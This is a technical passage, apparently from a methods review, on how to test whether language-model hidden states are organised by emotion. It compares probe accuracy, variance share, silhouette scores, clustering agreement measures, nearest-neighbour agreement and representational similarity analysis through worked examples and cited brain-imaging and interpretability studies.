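Suppose hidden states have 1,000 coordinates, each with independent noise of variance 1. Grief and rage stories differ by 6 along one axis, and stories with and without emotion words differ by 20 along another. All four kinds of story are equally common, as in the table with the widow's kitchen and the falsified report.

An ideal probe for emotion uses only the emotion axis, where the gap is 6 and the noise is 1. Its accuracy is $\Phi(3)$, or 99.9%. A simple probe whose weights are the difference between the two emotions' averages, taken over 96 stories each, would still be right about 99% of the time on new stories.

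But emotion accounts for only 0.8% of the variance. Each emotion mean lies 3 from the centre, so emotion contributes $3^2=9$ to a total of 1,109. The keywords contribute $10^2=100$, or 9%, and the noise contributes the remaining 1,000. The emotion axis does hold much more variance than an average direction, since a result that Wang and colleagues use as a baseline implies that a randomly chosen direction in 1,000 dimensions holds 0.1% on average. However, the 998 directions of pure noise together hold most of the variance.

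Emotion also contributes little to the distances between texts. Each of the 1,000 coordinates adds 2 to the average squared distance between two texts, a difference in emotion adds $6^2=36$, and a difference in keywords adds $20^2=400$. The last column of the table gives the distances after multiplying every text's emotion coordinate by ten, which stretches both the gap and the noise on that axis.

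| The two stories have | Typical distance | Typical distance after stretching |
|---|---|---|
| Same emotion, same keyword type | 44.7 | 46.9 |
| Different emotion, same keyword type | 45.1 | 76.1 |
| Same emotion, different keyword type | 49.0 | 51.0 |
| Different emotion, different keyword type | 49.4 | 78.7 |

In the original space, the story of the widow at her table is typically closer to the story of the falsified report (a distance of 45.1) than to the story of the woman who says she is devastated (49.0). Among stories with the same keyword type, a change of emotion adds 0.4 to the typical distance, while noise alone makes distances vary by about 1 from pair to pair. If a random story is compared with two others of the same keyword type, one with the same emotion and one with the other, the story with the same emotion is closer only about 63% of the time.

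After stretching, emotion's share of the variance is 43%, that of the keywords is 5%, and a difference in emotion matters far more than a difference in keywords. The ideal probe is 99.9% accurate in both spaces. Its score would be no help in telling which of them we were looking at. (Silhouette scores, which do respond to the difference, need their own explanation.)

A further variation shows why clusters by emotion are not enough for statement 4. If the gaps return to their original sizes, 6 for emotion and 20 for keywords, and the noise in every coordinate is reduced from 1 to 0.1, stories of the same kind are about 4.5 apart. Stories that differ only in emotion are about 7.5 apart, and stories that differ only in keywords are about 20.5 apart. Every story's nearest neighbours share its emotion, and the four kinds of story form four clean clusters. Yet keywords account for 84% of the variance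 and emotion for less than 8%, so an algorithm told to find two groups would split the stories by keyword.

Ordinary training can also produce a gap between how well a feature can be decoded and how much variance it explains. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two features of its input, one simple and one highly nonlinear. It got both right on new inputs. In the layer just before the output, where only a linear classification remained, the simple feature explained more than 50% of the variance and the complex one about 5%. On the axes with the most variance, the inputs formed clear clusters by the simple feature, with no visible trace of the complex one, so variance was a poor guide to what the network had computed. The network was small and its inputs were artificial, so emotion in a language model may behave differently.

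Some of Tehenan and colleagues' measurements also suggest structure confined to a few directions. They compared the average hidden state for combinations such as "diagonally above and to the right" with the sum of the averages for "above" and "right". In the full space at layer 24, the mean cosine similarity was 0.40, an angle of about 67°. It rose to 0.99 after they projected the vectors onto the first few principal components, the directions with the most variance. Adding the averages therefore closely reproduces the direction of the combination in the reduced space, but only loosely in the full one. Their conclusions are better supported than the remark about clusters, because they measured this geometry and also tested whether changing the hidden states changed the model's answers.

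### The converse: organised but not decodable

A label can also shape the arrangement of texts without being linearly decodable. If four tight clusters of texts lie at the corners of a square, and each diagonal pair has its own label, no straight line can separate the two labels, as Cover's count showed.

Two texts with the same label are equally likely to come from the same cluster, at a distance of about 0, or from opposite corners, at a distance of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, so their average distance is about 0.71. Two texts with different labels always come from neighbouring corners, so their distance is about 1. Texts with the same label are therefore closer on average, and each text's nearest neighbours all share its label. But the best straight line only separates one corner from the other three, which classifies 75% of the texts correctly.

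An ordinary logistic regression probe does even worse. The two labels have the same mean, the centre of the square, so the training loss is lowest when all the weights are zero and the probe gives every text a probability of 0.5. No other weights give an AUROC above 0.5 either, because each label's clusters are symmetric around the centre.

Sarcasm could produce such a pattern. If a model represented the tone of the words (positive or negative) on one axis and the pleasantness of the situation on the other, sincere texts, in which the two agree, would occupy one diagonal and sarcastic texts the other. But if the model also had a third direction for sarcasm itself, the four clusters would no longer lie in one plane, and a flat boundary could separate sarcastic texts from sincere ones. A network trained to output a label through a final linear layer has to create such a direction, as Lampinen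 and colleagues' network did for its complex feature.

The square also depends on what we mean by "organised". By the tests of neighbours and average distance, the label organises the space. Its share of the variance is zero, because the two means coincide. A large share of the variance would guarantee that a probe works. For two equally common emotions with Gaussian clouds of the same shape, the noise along the line between the means can't exceed the total noise, and the accuracy of the best probe is therefore at least

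$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{R}{1-R}}\right)$$

If a label accounts for 50% of the variance, a probe can decode it with at least 84% accuracy, and at 80% of the variance the minimum rises to 98%. In the 1,000-dimensional example, emotion accounts for only 0.8% of the variance, which guarantees just 54% accuracy, yet the probe achieved 99.9%. So a label with a large share of the variance must be decodable, but high probe accuracy is compatible with almost any share.

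All four combinations are therefore possible, if we judge organisation by distances:

| | Organises the space | Does not organise the space |
|---|---|---|
| **Linearly decodable** | The 1,000-dimensional example with the emotion axis stretched tenfold: 99.9% accuracy, distances of 46.9 within an emotion and 76.1 between emotions | The original example: 99.9% accuracy, distances of 44.7 and 45.1 |
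| **Not linearly decodable** | Same-label clusters at opposite corners of a square: AUROC of 0.5, average distances of 0.71 within a label and 1 between labels | Labels assigned by coin toss: AUROC of 0.5 on new texts, no difference in average distance |

The distances in the top row are for stories with the same keyword type.

### The same dispute over brain scans

Neuroscientists had the same argument earlier about patterns of brain activity. Lampinen and colleagues cite Ritchie and colleagues (2019) among those who warned that inferences from decoding can be logically invalid. In emotion research, the disputed inference was that if a classifier can tell fear from sadness, each emotion has a "signature" in the brain. *Discrete Neural Signatures of Basic Emotions* (Saarimäki, 2016) drew that conclusion, although it also reported evidence about arrangement: emotions that felt similar had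 similar brain patterns. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* (Azari, Westlin and colleagues, 2020) ran both kinds of test on the same data. Sixteen people in a scanner imagined scenarios meant to make them feel happy, sad or afraid. A classifier (a neural network, not a linear probe) identified the emotion 46% of the time, against 33% for guessing. A clustering method that never saw the labels found one cluster for eight of the people, two for six and three for the other two, and the clusters mixed all three emotions. Classification and clustering also disagreed on measurements of heart activity and ratings of film clips. Azari and colleagues allow that the emotion categories may be real but the measurements too noisy for clustering to find them, or that the labels may not match natural categories. The 1,000-dimensional example suggests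 a further possibility, that the emotions differ reliably in a few directions while something else accounts for most of the variance. The classifier's accuracy was too low for the data to settle which explanation is right.

Skerry and Saxe (2015) had already compared rival explanations of how the brain represents emotions in *Neural Representations of Emotion Are Organized around Abstract Event Features*. They scanned 22 people reading 200 short stories about 20 emotions, such as one about a traveller whose airline loses her luggage. Classifiers could identify the emotion at better than the 5% chance level in every brain region they had selected for its role in thinking about other people's minds. But they pointed out that this could be possible if a region represented emotions "by coding only a single dimension or feature", so they also tested which description of the stories best predicted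 the distances between the brain patterns for the 20 emotions. The candidates included valence and arousal, six basic emotions, the words in the stories, and 38 features of the events, such as whether someone had caused the situation on purpose. In one part of the prefrontal cortex, the event features had an average correlation of 0.08 with the brain distances, compared with 0.06 for valence and arousal, 0.05 for the basic emotions, and 0.02 for both word frequencies and a model that treated all 20 emotions as equally distinct. These correlations are small and come from noisy individual scans, but the event features' advantage in that region was statistically significant. The best predictor varied by region, and in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex it was word frequencies.

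In later brain-imaging studies, results have continued to differ by region and material. *Modality-specific brain representations during automatic processing of face, voice and body expressions* reports a case similar to that of emotion and keywords. Classifiers could detect emotion in the primary auditory cortex, but the type of stimulus (face, voice or body) had a strong effect there, and within each type the similarities between patterns showed no clear grouping by emotion. Ma and Kragel (2026), in *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system*, tested directly for an arrangement by valence and arousal. People in a scanner followed gradual changes from one emotion to another, shown through faces or phrases. For both faces and phrases, the signal in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex varied with the direction of movement through the valence–arousal space, in a six-fold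 pattern characteristic of "grid-like" codes. This is compatible with Skerry and Saxe's conclusion that the patterns in their regions did not reduce to valence and arousal, since they never denied that these dimensions contribute.

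## Measuring organisation with clusters

Researchers have two main ways to test whether texts in a representation space cluster by emotion. They can group the texts by emotion label and measure how compact and separate the groups are, usually with a silhouette score. They can also cluster the texts without the labels, using k-means or a similar algorithm, and then compare the clusters with the labels. Both methods rely on distances, so stretching the space affects their results, even though it leaves an ideal probe's accuracy unchanged.

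### The silhouette

Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, introduced the silhouette as a score for a single point. For a grief story, let $a$ be its mean distance to the other grief stories. Then take each of the other emotions in turn, compute the story's mean distance to the stories with that label, and let $b$ be the smallest of these means. The silhouette of the story is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

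Dividing by the larger of the two distances keeps the result between −1 and 1. A story with $a=4$ and $b=5$ scores 0.2. If the distances are swapped, it scores −0.2, which means it lies closer to some other emotion than to its own. The silhouette score of a collection is usually the average of its stories' scores.

We can calculate the silhouettes in the 1,000-dimensional example from its typical distances. We first leave out the keyword difference, so that stories differ only in emotion and noise. Here $a$ is 44.72 and $b$ is 45.12, so the silhouette for emotion is $0.40/45.12$, or about 0.009.

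With the keywords restored, half of the stories in each emotion group differ from any given story in keyword type, so $a$ becomes the average of 44.7 and 49.0, and $b$ the average of 45.1 and 49.4. The silhouette for emotion falls slightly, to 0.008. Grouping the same stories by keyword type instead gives $a=44.9$, $b=49.2$ and a silhouette of 0.086. This is about ten times the silhouette for emotion, although an ideal probe would almost never misclassify either property. Stretching the emotion axis tenfold reverses the order, giving silhouettes of about 0.37 for emotion and 0.05 for keywords.

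A score of 0.009 reflects weak grouping rather than none, because it is an average of many small positive numbers. If the groups are large, about 99.9% of the stories in the version without keywords have a silhouette above zero. Nearly every story is closer on average to stories of its own emotion than to those of any other, but by less than 1% of the distance.

### Why the values are so small

*Statistical power for cluster analysis* (2020) gives the usual thresholds for the score, with values above 0.5 counting as evidence of clusters and values above 0.7 as strong evidence. The variance share $R$ from the previous section explains why hidden states can score far below these thresholds even when the structure is real.

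Take two equally large groups, and write $W$ for the variance within them and $B$ for the variance between their means, so that $R=B/(W+B)$. In many dimensions, distances vary little around their typical values, which are $\sqrt{2W}$ within a group and $\sqrt{2W+4B}$ between groups. Substituting these for $a$ and $b$ gives

$$s\approx 1-\sqrt{\frac{1-R}{1+R}}$$

When $R$ is small, the silhouette is almost equal to $R$. A two-way label would have to account for 60% of the total variance to reach a silhouette of 0.5, and 83% to reach 0.7. Emotion is unlikely to reach either figure, because hidden states also vary with topic, length, style and much else.

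The silhouette also falls as the number of dimensions grows, for the same reason. With the gap between grief and rage fixed at 6, it is about 0.4 in ten dimensions, 0.08 in 100, 0.009 in 1,000 and 0.002 in 4,096. The best probe is 99.9% accurate in all four cases.

Powell (2022), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love the curse of dimensionality*, is more optimistic about such scores. In high dimensions, a point's nearest and farthest neighbours tend to become almost equally distant, so Powell tested whether scores like the silhouette can still identify the right number of clusters. Powell simulated data with five clusters in 5 to 350 dimensions, ran k-means with the right number of clusters and with slightly too few and too many, and measured how far the score for the right number stood out from the others. When the clusters were well separated, the right number stood out at least as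 clearly in high dimensions as in low ones on 23 of the 24 scores tested.

Part of the reason is that Powell's clusters differed along many coordinates. Even in the version with the highest proportion of irrelevant coordinates, half were informative, so adding dimensions added signal as well as noise. If an emotion is confined to one direction out of thousands, adding dimensions doesn't add signal in this way. Powell's result does support comparing scores within one space instead of comparing each score with a fixed threshold.

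Comparing silhouettes between spaces is riskier. *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking* (Rautenstrauch and Ohler, 2025) examines how biologists use silhouettes to judge methods for combining measurements of individual cells from different laboratories. The biologists had changed Rousseeuw's procedure in two ways. They used known cell types as the groups instead of clusters found by an algorithm, and they compared scores across different representations of the same cells. Known labels can produce groups of any shape, including long, bent or split ones, but silhouette scores are higher for compact, round ones. On one dataset, uncombined measurements scored almost the same as poorly combined ones. Researchers make both changes when they compare silhouettes for emotion labels across two language models.

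In the low-noise variant of the 1,000-dimensional example, each emotion splits into one tight cluster per keyword type. The silhouette for emotion is only 0.13 because $a$ includes the distance to the emotion's other cluster, which is far away.

### Eight emotions against two kinds of wording

To test whether emotion or wording organises a space more, Keeman compares the silhouette for eight emotions with the silhouette for two kinds of text. This comparison favours the kinds of text. With eight groups, $b$ is the smallest of seven mean distances, so it tends to be lower than with two groups, where it is the mean distance to the only other group.

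Part of this bias comes from chance. Suppose we assign stories to groups at random. With two groups, $a$ and $b$ are averages over equally random sets of stories, so neither tends to be larger, and the expected silhouette is about 0. With eight groups, the seven candidates for $b$ scatter around the same value as $a$, and the lowest of them is usually below $a$, so the score is usually negative. For groups of 22 stories in the 1,000-dimensional example without keywords, the expected score is about −0.006, which is large compared with the real effect of 0.009.

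The silhouette expected by chance isn't always zero, so the researcher compares the real silhouette with a shuffled-label baseline, which is the average silhouette after shuffling the labels as in a permutation test. *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* (2025) sorts university students into groups by their academic records. The groups had a silhouette of 0.318, and 100 shuffles averaged −0.122. In an emotion study, it's best to shuffle separately among the stories with emotion words and among those without, so that each shuffled emotion has the same proportion of stories with emotion words as the real one.

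The rest of the bias comes from emotions lying at unequal distances. Shuffling can't remove it, because the baseline is computed from shuffled groups, which are all about equally far apart. Suppose grief is 2 away from sadness and 6 away from each of six other emotions, with the same noise as before. Its silhouette is computed only against sadness, the nearest emotion, and comes to 0.001. If we instead compute a two-group silhouette for grief with each emotion separately, six of the seven are 0.009 and the average is nearly 0.008.

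Rautenstrauch and Ohler call a closely related fault the "nearest-cluster issue". In their field, the aim is for cells from different laboratories to mix, so a silhouette near 0 counts as success. But a laboratory's cells can reach 0 by overlapping with cells from only one other laboratory, even if they are far from all the rest. They propose redefining $b$ as the mean distance to all points outside the group. This also gives nearly 0.008 for the grief example.

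The other remedy is to compare emotions in pairs, which makes the test against wording fairer because both scores then come from two groups. Eight emotions form 28 pairs. For each pair, the researcher takes only the stories with those two emotions, computes one silhouette for emotion and one for wording on the same stories, and then averages each over the pairs. A shuffled baseline is still useful because each pair contains few stories.

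Unequal group sizes also distort the score. *Composite Silhouette* (2026) distinguishes averaging over all points, the usual practice, from averaging within each group and then across groups. Suppose 97 admiring comments have a mean silhouette of 0.2 and three grieving ones have a mean of −0.3. The average over comments is 0.185, which hides the grief group's poor separation. The average over groups is −0.05, but it gives three comments half the weight. Neither average is right for every purpose, so a study of unbalanced labels should report both. *When Does the Silhouette Score Work?* (2025), on clusters in networks, adds that a small group next to a much larger one is especially likely to score badly.

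### Grouping the texts without labels

K-means begins with $k$ provisional centres, often $k$ randomly chosen texts. It assigns each text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its assigned texts, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. No step increases the total squared distance from texts to their centres. Lowering this distance is equivalent to raising $R$, so k-means in effect searches for the grouping into $k$ clusters that accounts for the most variance. The clusters will match emotion only if grouping the texts by emotion accounts for close to as much variance as the best possible grouping into $k$ clusters.

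K-means can get stuck in a poor solution. Fränti (2026) notes in *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?* that guaranteeing the best grouping may take exponential time, but running k-means repeatedly from different starting points has a good chance of success when clusters overlap. Researchers then keep the run with the smallest total squared distance between points and their cluster centres.

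The next step is to compare the clusters with the emotion labels. The clusters have arbitrary numbers instead of names, so accuracy is not directly available. One solution is to look at pairs of texts. The Rand index is the share of all pairs on which the two groupings agree, either because both put the two texts together or because both keep them apart. Its weakness is that most pairs are apart in any grouping with many groups. If 96 stories are divided equally among eight emotions and a random procedure also makes eight groups of 12, the Rand index is already 0.80 on average. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) subtracts this chance level:

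$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{\mathrm{RI}-\mathbb E[\mathrm{RI}]}{1-\mathbb E[\mathrm{RI}]}$$

Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated ones score 0 on average. The expected value $\mathbb E[\mathrm{RI}]$ is normally calculated by assuming that the texts are shuffled at random while every group keeps its size. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) derives the expected value under other assumptions, such as drawing at random from all groupings with the same number of clusters, and the adjusted score changes with the assumption.

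Adjusted mutual information (AMI) is based on entropy, which measures how uncertain we are about a text's group before seeing the text. For groups that contain fractions $p_1, p_2,\dots$ of the texts, the entropy is $H=-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j$. The mutual information $\mathrm{MI}$ is the amount by which knowing a text's cluster reduces our uncertainty about its emotion. Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2015), in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, give the adjusted form for clusters $U$ and labels $V$ as

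$$\mathrm{AMI}=\frac{\mathrm{MI}-\mathbb E[\mathrm{MI}]}{\tfrac12\big(H(U)+H(V)\big)-\mathbb E[\mathrm{MI}]}$$

They show that ARI and AMI belong to a single family of measures, and recommend ARI when the true groups are large and equal in size and AMI when sizes are unequal and some groups are small. This favours AMI for GoEmotions and ARI for Keeman's balanced stories, although the groups in those stories are not large. Fränti similarly points out that the largest clusters dominate ARI when sizes are unequal.

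The choice of $k$ affects the result as much as the choice of measure. Setting $k$ to the number of emotions forces the algorithm to produce that many groups whether or not the space contains them. Iyer and colleagues therefore also vary $k$ from 2 to 35 and, for each value, record the silhouette of the clusters, their AMI with the labels, and how well runs from different random starts agree by ARI. If the runs disagree, the clusters depend more on the starting points than on the data.

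The low-noise example, with its four clean clusters, shows what a sweep can reveal. These are the values for a large collection of stories:

| Clusters requested | What k-means finds | Silhouette of the clusters | AMI with keywords | AMI with emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The two keyword types | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | The four kinds of story | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A researcher who tried only $k=2$ would find no trace of emotion, and one who tried only $k=4$ would find emotion and keywords equally strong. At $k=4$, every cluster contains a single emotion and a single keyword type, but neither AMI reaches 1 because the measure penalises clusters that are finer than the labels. For emotion, the mutual information is $\ln 2$, while the average of the two entropies is $1.5\ln 2$. ARI penalises the finer clusters more heavily and gives 0.5.

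The silhouette score is highest at two clusters here, although the four clusters are perfectly clean. *When Does the Silhouette Score Work?* reports the same tendency in networks, where a few large clusters scored higher when the separation was weak or moderate. A peak at $k=2$ therefore identifies the coarsest strong division, which may well contain finer groups. Researchers can instead pick the $k$ whose grouping agrees most with the true labels, but Romano and colleagues warn that some agreement measures then tend to give higher scores to groupings with many clusters.

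Absolute scores are hard to interpret. Fränti reports a clustering of artificial data in which 18 of 100 clusters were in the wrong place, yet normalised mutual information, a measure similar to AMI but not corrected for chance, was 0.96. Fränti prefers to count the misplaced clusters. This works well when the true clusters are known to exist, as in artificial data, but the emotion studies are partly trying to find out whether emotions form clusters at all.

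A clustering algorithm will also find groups in data that have none, and shuffling the labels does not detect this error. K-means puts nearby texts together by design, so its clusters will nearly always have a better silhouette than the same labels in random order. The result on student records is open to this objection because the shuffled labels came from a clustering procedure. A stricter baseline comes from scrambling the data and rerunning the whole procedure.

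*Structural Pattern Mining in Inka Khipus* (2026) compared real and shuffled data for khipus, the knotted cords on which the Inka kept records. The study described each khipu by 27 features and clustered the khipus. It then shuffled the values of each feature separately, which preserves the range of values but destroys any relation between features, and clustered the shuffled data in the same way 1,000 times. The real khipus had a silhouette score of 0.062, while the shuffled ones averaged 0.259. Without this baseline, the small positive score could have been mistaken for weak evidence that khipus fall into types.

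The grouping can depend on the algorithm. K-means works best on round clusters of similar size, and it may split a long cluster or merge a small one into a large neighbour. Methods that join the closest texts step by step can find irregularly shaped clusters, but stray points can distort their results. Iyer and colleagues found that one of their grouping results was less consistent when they used a method of this kind, but they also changed the distance measure, so either change could be responsible. If a grouping appears with only one algorithm, it is safer to attribute it to that algorithm than to the space.

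### Graded emotions and nearest neighbours

Emotions may not form clusters. Annoyance shades into anger and anger into rage, and a model could represent all three along a continuum. Such a space would be well organised by emotion but would have no gaps for a clustering algorithm to find.

Suppose texts lie evenly along a line from the most unpleasant to the most pleasant. K-means with $k=2$ cuts the line in the middle. The silhouette of the two halves is 0.63, above the usual threshold for evidence of clusters, even though there is almost no gap between the texts on either side of the cut. The silhouette drops to 0.59 with three segments and about 0.54 with eight. A sweep over $k$ would therefore peak at $k=2$, although the texts don form separate clusters. The sweep cannot select a single group, because the silhouette is undefined for $k=1$. A peak at two clusters that match positive and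 negative emotion is thus compatible with both two real groups and a smooth scale of pleasantness.

Nearest-neighbour agreement suits this kind of structure better because it doesn't require gaps. For each text, the researcher finds the $m$ closest texts and checks how similar their labels are. With categories, the score is the share of neighbours that have the same label. With a numerical label $y$, such as pleasantness, it is the average difference

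$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac1m\sum_{j\in N_m(i)}|y_i-y_j|$$

where $N_m(i)$ is the set of the $m$ nearest neighbours of text $i$, and a lower value means better agreement. If the line above runs from 0 to 1 and holds many texts, the average difference is close to 0. After shuffling, it is about 0.33.

Wen and Tan (2026), in *Beyond Generative Decoding*, used this measure on sentiment. They adapted Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that takes text, sound and video, to rate YouTube clips of people giving opinions. Human ratings of the clips run from −3 (very negative) to +3 (very positive). For 600 test clips, Wen and Tan took the last token's hidden state at the final layer and compared each clip's rating with those of its ten nearest neighbours. The average difference was 0.950, against 1.896 when they shuffled the ratings. With 5 or 20 neighbours, the difference was again about half that for shuffled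 ratings. Two-dimensional plots of the same hidden states showed a gradual change from negative to positive.

The measurement doesn't support Wen and Tan's conclusion that the pretrained model "already arranges" its input by sentiment, because the hidden states come from the adapted model, which was trained to produce a sentiment score from exactly this vector. Repeating the measurement on the original model would show whether the conclusion holds. Clips from the same video could also inflate the agreement, since they share a speaker, a subject and often an opinion. The shuffled baseline can't isolate this effect, because shuffling all the ratings breaks the link between clips from the same video along with every other link. Counting only neighbours from other videos would remove the effect, and an emotion study could likewise count only neighbours on other topics.

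Neighbour agreement also needs a baseline when categories differ in size. In the set of 97 admiring and three grieving comments, two comments chosen at random have the same label about 94% of the time.

In the original 1,000-dimensional example, with about 50 stories of each of the four kinds, roughly three quarters of a story's nearest neighbours would share its emotion, compared with 50% by chance, and almost all would share its keyword type. These percentages are easier to interpret than silhouettes of 0.008 and 0.086, and they rank emotion and keywords in the same order. But neighbour agreement, like probe accuracy, has a ceiling. In the low-noise variant it is 100% for both emotion and keywords, so it can't show that keywords account for far more of the variance.

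High dimensions also cause a problem with "hubs", which Powell describes as points that are among the nearest neighbours of a large fraction of the dataset. Powell warns that hubs can make neighbour-based analysis meaningless. If one grief story is a neighbour of half the collection, its label counts once for each of those texts. Researchers can check for hubs by counting how often each text appears in the neighbour lists.

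Neighbour agreement also measures only local structure. If grief, sadness and joy each occupy their own region and few texts lie near a border, the score is the same whether grief is next to sadness or next to joy.

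## Measuring organisation with similarities

Unlike neighbour agreement, some measures use the similarity of every pair of texts, so they reflect the whole arrangement. They also reflect how strongly each feature affects the hidden states, which a probe's accuracy does not measure.

### Similarity within and between emotions

The simplest of these measures is the average cosine similarity between texts that express the same emotion, minus the average between texts that express different ones. A value of zero means two grief stories are no more alike than a grief story and a rage story.

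The gap between the same-emotion and different-emotion averages depends on which pairs go into them. The four stories about grief and rage include one of each with emotion words and one of each without. Suppose the cosine similarity is 0.4 for two stories with the same emotion and different wording, 0.7 for two with different emotions and the same wording, and 0.3 when both differ. The same-emotion average is 0.4, and the different-emotion average, over two pairs at 0.7 and two at 0.3, is 0.5. The gap is −0.1, even though sharing an emotion raises similarity from 0.3 to 0.4 when the wording differs. It is negative because every same-emotion pair differs in wording, while half of the different-emotion pairs share it. In another collection the error could go the other way. If most of the grief stories used emotion words and most of the rage stories didn't, shared wording would create a positive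 gap even in a model that didn't encode emotion.

The remedy is to use only pairs of one story with emotion words and one without. The gap is then $0.4-0.3=0.1$, and shared wording can't have produced it because the stories in each pair don't share wording. Keeman calculates the gap this way. A shared topic could still produce it, since Keeman's crowdsourced stories with emotion words weren't controlled for topic, and some of the grief stories in both sets may be about bereavement.

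Iyer and colleagues similarly compare the average vectors for each emotion label, testing whether labels from the same family, such as annoyance and anger, are more alike than labels from different families. Averages are much less noisy than single texts. In the 1,000-dimensional example without keywords, with the overall mean subtracted, two grief stories have a cosine similarity of about 0.009, while the averages of two separate sets of 100 grief stories have a similarity of about 0.47. A clear pattern among averages is therefore weak evidence that individual texts cluster by emotion.

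To tell whether emotion matters more than wording, we also have to compare this gap with the matching gap for wording, calculated only from pairs with different emotions. In the four stories, the wording gap is $0.7-0.3=0.4$, four times the gap for emotion.

### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares all the rival features in one framework. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced it in neuroscience in 2008, and Skerry and Saxe's comparison of event features with valence and arousal was an analysis of this kind. It has three steps:

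1. Measure the dissimilarity of every pair of texts and put the results in a table, the observed dissimilarity matrix.
2. For each rival feature, build the matrix we would see if nothing else mattered. For a category such as emotion, the entry is 0 for two texts in the same category and 1 for two in different categories. For a numerical feature, such as length, it is the difference between the two values.
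3. Correlate the entries of the observed matrix with those of each predicted matrix.

With dissimilarity defined as one minus the cosine similarity, the four stories give six pairs:

| Pair | Observed | Keyword prediction | Emotion prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grief with emotion words, grief without | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Rage with emotion words, rage without | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Grief with emotion words, rage with | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
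| Grief without emotion words, rage without | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Grief with emotion words, rage without | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Grief without emotion words, rage with | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |

The observed column has a Pearson correlation of 0.97 with the keyword prediction and −0.28 with the emotion prediction, so by this measure the four stories are organised by wording rather than emotion.

A probe could still identify the emotion. Four vectors of length 1 can have exactly these similarities, with both grief stories at 0.32 on an emotion axis and both rage stories at −0.32. On another axis, the stories with emotion words are at 0.5 and those without are at −0.5. If new stories scattered around these positions with a standard deviation of 0.1 along the emotion axis, a probe would classify 99.9% of them correctly.

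The negative correlation is an artefact of the small design and doesn't mean that emotion pushes stories of the same kind apart. No pair in the table shares both emotion and wording, so the two predictions are themselves correlated at −0.5. A space that reflected wording and nothing else would therefore score −0.5 on emotion, and −0.28 is higher than that. Fitting both predictions together shows the contribution of each:

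$$\text{dissimilarity}=0.2+0.4\times\text{keyword}+0.1\times\text{emotion}$$

This fits all six entries exactly, and its coefficients are the two gaps calculated earlier. With ten stories of each kind instead of one, the correlation between the predictions would shrink to about −0.03, and the problem would almost disappear. The results also depend on the type of correlation. Some researchers use Spearman's, which compares only the rank order of the entries and here gives 0.87 for keywords and 0 for emotion.

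A correlation of 0.97 is not decisive here, because there are only three ways to divide four stories into two pairs, so a meaningless division would have a one-in-three chance of fitting best. Larger collections raise a subtler problem, because the entries of the matrix aren't independent. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) compares matrices for 21 emotions, and each emotion appears in 20 of the 210 pairs. Jeong therefore advises against the standard significance test, although a figure in the same paper includes its result, p = 7.7 × 10⁻⁵¹. A permutation test is sound if it shuffles the labels of the texts rather than the entries of the matrix.

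A score is also easier to interpret when we know how high it could go. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) compared tables of similarities among 171 emotions across six versions of Google's Gemma 2. Agreement between versions, measured by the cosine between their tables, was 0.992 to 0.996. To test whether noise alone could explain the small differences, Hollowell repeatedly resampled the stories behind each emotion and compared each model with itself. In every model, 95% of these comparisons scored at least 0.9976, so the differences between models were larger than the choice of stories could explain. Where the data are noisier, as with Skerry and Saxe's brain scans, even a correct prediction may correlate only weakly with the observed matrix.

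### Two predictions in competition

Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, used RSA to follow small language models through training, aiming to resolve a puzzle about next-token prediction. A long passage of text rarely occurs twice, so each usually comes with only one correct next token. Under a theory called neural collapse, a network trained long enough on single correct labels should put all inputs with the same label at one point and space the labels equally far apart. That arrangement would not reflect similarities in meaning between labels, yet language models do learn them.

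Zhao and colleagues' first experiment used an artificial language with two colours and four shapes. Each input consisted of an identification number, a variant of a colour and a variant of a shape, such as "768 Dark_Red Small_Circle", and the correct next token was a label, in this case "Red_Circle". There were 800 inputs and eight labels. They built two predicted matrices of similarities rather than dissimilarities, which makes no difference to the method. In the semantic matrix, the similarity of two inputs is the number of attributes they share, so a red circle and a red square score 1, and two red circles score 2. In the label-only matrix, two inputs score 1 if they have the same label and 0 otherwise, so a red square is as different from a red circle as a blue star is.

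The observed matrix, taken from the last layer, matched the semantic prediction best early in training. The correlation came close to 1 in some models and then declined, while the correlation with the label-only prediction kept rising. The largest models showed both stages most clearly, so the early arrangement did not arise because the models had too few dimensions to separate the labels.

The two predictions overlap because both give the highest similarity to inputs with the same label. Their correlation, calculated from the proportions of colours and shapes, is about 0.71, so even a fully collapsed network would score 0.71 on the semantic prediction. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the same-label pairs. The semantic pattern remained, which means that inputs with different labels were closer together if they shared an attribute. An emotion study could also leave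 out pairs with the same emotion label and test whether grief still lies closer to sadness than to joy.

A probe would probably have missed the change. When eight points are equally spaced in seven or more dimensions, a flat boundary can separate any group of them from the rest. A probe for "red" could therefore be 100% accurate both when the red labels lay together and after they had become no closer to each other than to the blue ones.

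These results come from small models that saw the same data up to 10,000 times, whereas large language models see most of their training text only once or a few times. The decline was also weaker in a third, more complex language, where narrow models kept much of the semantic arrangement. The study is useful here as an example of method, but it is not enough to conclude that emotional structure fades as language models train. The label-driven arrangement was generally strongest near the output, while earlier layers could keep the semantic one, so the choice of layer in an emotion study may determine which prediction the results support.

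### From similarities to probes

Harvey and colleagues found their link between geometry and decoding for linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), a close relative of RSA that researchers often use to compare two networks.

Let $X$ be the table of hidden states from one network, with a row for each of $M$ texts and the average row subtracted. Let $z$ be a target, meaning one number for each text, such as 1 for grief and −1 for rage. A linear readout with weights $w$ gives each text a number, and the outputs together are $Xw$. Harvey and colleagues choose the weights that maximise

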